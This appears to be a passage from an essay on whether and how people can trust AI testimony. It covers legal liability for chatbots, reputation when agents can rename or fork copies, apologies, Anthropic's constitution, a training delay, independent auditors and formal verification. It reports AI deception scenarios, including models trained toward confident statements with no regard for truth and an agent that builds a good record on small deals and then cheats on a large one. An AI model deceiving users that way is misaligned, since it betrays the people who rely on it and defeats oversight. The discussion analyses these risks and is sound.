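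Developers adjust a model when it gives wrong answers, which can make later answers more accurate. A defender of AI could call this punishment for false statements, but Butlin and Viebahn ask whether those who interact with the speaker can sanction it. A user who gets a false answer can complain, and the company may use the complaint to train another version, but the user can't make it do so. Training is more like an upbringing than a punishment, since it may produce an honest speaker but doesn't give the person who was deceived a way to sanction it.

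Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "virtual jail". Suppose an operator writes in a model's instructions that it has been punished for misconduct. The model may produce remorseful text and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the conversation. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that largely determine its behaviour, stay the same throughout. A model that kept learning could retain the lesson, but Hu and colleagues point out that its behaviour would also keep changing, which would make its past conduct a worse guide to its future conduct.

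Even so, people may want to punish AI. In a survey they cite of 3,559 people, respondents wanted to punish AI systems while recognising that punishment would neither deter the systems nor make them suffer for what they had done.

### Making people answer for the machine

The natural solution is to sanction a human instead. Butlin and Viebahn discuss proxy assertions, which an AI generates on a person's behalf, and courts have begun to treat some chatbots in a similar way. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for false statements by its website's chatbot. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party. A Canadian court had reached a similar decision in 2024.

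Liability gives a company a reason to prevent falsehoods, but the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the profit from them. If a false answer brings a clinic €20 and only one misled patient in 500 sues and wins, each successful suit must cost the clinic more than €10,000 to make the falsehoods unprofitable. Many harmful answers never lead to a lawsuit, because the patient doesn't discover the error or the loss is too small to be worth a lawyer's time.

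In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong if it applies to everything a machine produces. An old thermometer can justify a belief about the temperature if its readings have always matched those of other thermometers, even if its manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The claim is more plausible for testimony, where the listener relies on someone's word.

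A responsible owner also does not replace a speaker in every respect. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that the commitments people make in speech are tied to the particular speaker. A patient can ask a doctor how she knows that a treatment is safe, and hold her to her answer. A clinic can pay compensation for what its chatbot said, but its staff may not know why the chatbot said it.

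Hu and colleagues add that this solution needs an owner people can find. It works for a company's customer-service chatbot, but less well when one AI agent hands a task to another, which hands it to a third, or when an agent keeps running after its owner has abandoned it.

### Expelling a copy

Knight's initiates can rely on one another partly because a liar may lose her place in the group. Hu and colleagues describe three ways operators can make such a loss meaningless for AI agents. An operator can keep a trusted name while replacing the model behind it, drop a name with a bad record, or copy a trusted agent and alter the copy.

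In the earlier model of a liar who can join another group, the burden of re-entry, *R*, deters her from lying. An AI agent can take a new name with almost no effort or expense, so its *R* is close to zero. If *R* is zero, the threat of expulsion deters no lies, however good the group is at catching liars.

A deposit could raise *R* if an operator had to leave money with a neutral party and forfeited it when its agent deceived someone. Hu and colleagues accept that large enough deposits could make it uneconomic to keep creating new identities, though they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation. But if one deposit of 8 units covered 1,000 copies, and all of them could deceive people before anyone made a claim, the operator would risk only 0.008 units per copy. The initiation scar had the same weakness, since a liar could use one scar to cheat 20 camps.

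But copying also has an advantage for listeners. One copy's dishonesty is stronger evidence about the other copies than a man's dishonesty is about his brother, because copies with the same weights, instructions and tools will probably have the same faults. People can use this evidence only if they know that two agents are the same. Hu and colleagues propose using cryptography to tie an agent's name to its components, so that changing any of them would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. This would make a good record more informative, but it would not make exclusion matter to the agent, and the operator would still be the one losing customers.

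### Warmth and apologies

People often judge sincerity by signs of feeling, such as blushing, which Frank considered hard to fake. But a chatbot can produce "I'm so sorry, I should have checked that" as easily as any other sentence.

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz observe that people can express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust by apologising. They argue that a chatbot using the same words is echoing what people say and is probably not the kind of agent that can apologise. By Rappaport's reasoning, the missing remorse would not matter, since even an insincere apology can commit a person to doing better. But with a chatbot there is no one to hold to the commitment, especially if it keeps no record of the conversation.

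DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that a common training method leads models to make confident statements with no regard for whether they are true. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings, which he argues rewards the appearance of sincerity over accuracy. This happens less when raters check the facts, because accuracy then also earns high ratings, but checking takes longer than noticing a friendly tone.

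An apology can still be useful as information. If a chatbot withdraws a claim and cites a source that contradicts it, the user can check the source. Expressing regret doesn't help the user check the claim, and it may do harm if it leads the user to trust the next answer more.

### Who accepts a charter?

Some companies publish the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic announced such a charter in *Claude's new constitution* in January 2026 and uses the charter in training. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Under the charter, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight.

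At first sight, training on a constitution resembles a liturgy. Claude did not write the text, and training exposes it to the principles far more often than a monk hears the Mass. Like the early Confucians' rituals, the training may form habits that carry over to new situations. There is some evidence that constitutions affect behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which about a thousand Americans helped Anthropic draft an alternative constitution, and the resulting model behaved measurably differently.

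A charter can affect a model that hasn't accepted it. A model whose company trains it on a charter has no more say than the prisoner whose captors drag him to a baptism. If training makes the model almost certain to say that it accepts the charter, that statement isn't evidence of acceptance. Anthropic doesn't assume in its charter that the training has succeeded, since it puts oversight first because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

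The better answer is that the company accepts the charter. By publishing it, Anthropic lets outsiders compare what Claude does with what the company wanted it to do, just as the Maring dance let hosts identify the men who failed them. But unlike Anthropic, a Maring dancer could not rewrite the terms of his pledge. Hu and colleagues call a self from such a document "versioned" and "forkable", meaning that its maker can revise it and others can produce variants. A charter would bind its maker more firmly if other people had to agree to changes or could penalise the company for ignoring it.

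### A delay of six weeks

A company can also try to show its commitment by giving something up. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI. He presents the company's voluntary actions as a "demonstration of our belief" in the principles behind these laws.

One of these actions was to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

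Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay would have a much smaller effect. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. They think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

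That figure measures how much time the world gains, but a signal depends on how much the company loses. The two are related. If other research makes up for nearly all of the delay, the company probably falls only slightly behind its rivals.

Suppose announcing a delay wins a company trust worth 5 units, whether or not it cares about safety. Waiting would lose any company 6 units, but a careful one would gain 4 from the extra security, leaving a net loss of 2. Only the careful company would then delay, so outsiders could tell it from a careless one. But if waiting lost either company only 1 unit, because its staff had plenty of other work, the careless company would announce a delay too.

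A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and be spending the time on the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a pretence, but that depends on employees who know the truth and are willing to say so.

Repeated sacrifices would be more convincing, just as regular observance shows more than a single ordeal. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model of this kind for research into greater capabilities. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that continuing this practice would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

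Even a very expensive delay would be evidence about the company, not about what its model later says. A listener would still have to infer that a careful company makes a truthful model, much as Knight's listeners infer that a woman who endured an ordeal will tell the truth about bison.

### Auditors with keys

Outsiders with access to the company could find out whether a delay was real. Amodei proposes that the law require leading AI companies to give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators voluntarily. Such access is more useful than another sacrifice because evaluators can examine the training, the safeguards and the model itself.

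In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) objects to comparing such evaluators to banking regulators. He argues that bank supervision works because governments can impose serious penalties. He also doubts that a company's moral concerns can ever match its interests, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

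Karpf is right that observation needs consequences, just as Maring pledges needed neighbours who would punish a man for breaking them. Governments can impose consequences, but so can customers and employees, by leaving after a damning report. They will leave only if evaluators are free to publish what they find. Hu and colleagues cite research finding that audits rarely lead to anyone being held to account.

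### Checking instead of trusting

There is a good case that AI doesn't need a substitute for ritual. Mathematicians can have an AI write a proof in a formal language and have a separate program check every step. They only need to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, so they don't need to know whether the AI is honest, patient or afraid of punishment.

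To the listener from the earlier example, a true report is worth 2 units and a false one costs 8. Suppose she can check a report for *k* units before acting. If the chance that it is true is *p*, checking every report yields

2*p* − *k*.

When *p* is only 30 per cent, this is still positive if *k* is below 0.6. Easy checking therefore makes even a very unreliable speaker useful, which ritual could not do. At 95 per cent, believing every report without checking yields 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 8, or 1.5 units, so checking is worthwhile only if *k* is below 0.4. As AI becomes more accurate, people will have less reason to check it, and the remaining errors will be more likely to get through.

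A track record can be a basis for trust when checking every answer is impractical. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on questions like these is below 1 per cent. This is better evidence than any initiation provides. The participants in the coin-tossing experiment likewise relied on their partner's record rather than his religious profile.

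The record has to come from the same system and the same kind of question, but companies can update a model without changing its name. Hu and colleagues also warn that an agent could quickly build a good record on thousands of small transactions and then cheat on a large one. Galdin and Silbert found that visible characteristics, including reputation on the website, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in workers' ability. That may be because a few customer ratings reveal little. A model that has answered thousands of test questions can have a much fuller record.

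Advice is harder to check than a proof. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and follows its advice, she never finds out how the other choice would have turned out. She can check the facts it gave her about pay and pensions, but she can't easily tell whether it left out a consideration that would have changed her mind, or whether its maker had something to gain from her decision. She can't learn much about either from a record of correct answers in mathematics.

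Private testimony is harder still, because an AI agent may be the only witness to what a seller offered during a negotiation, or to what it did itself while its owner was asleep. A complete log that the agent can't alter would let people check much of this testimony, though someone would have to keep the log and someone would have to read it. An AI watching the valley could send the hunters a photograph of the bison, but since AI can also generate photographs, they would have to know that this one came from the camera.
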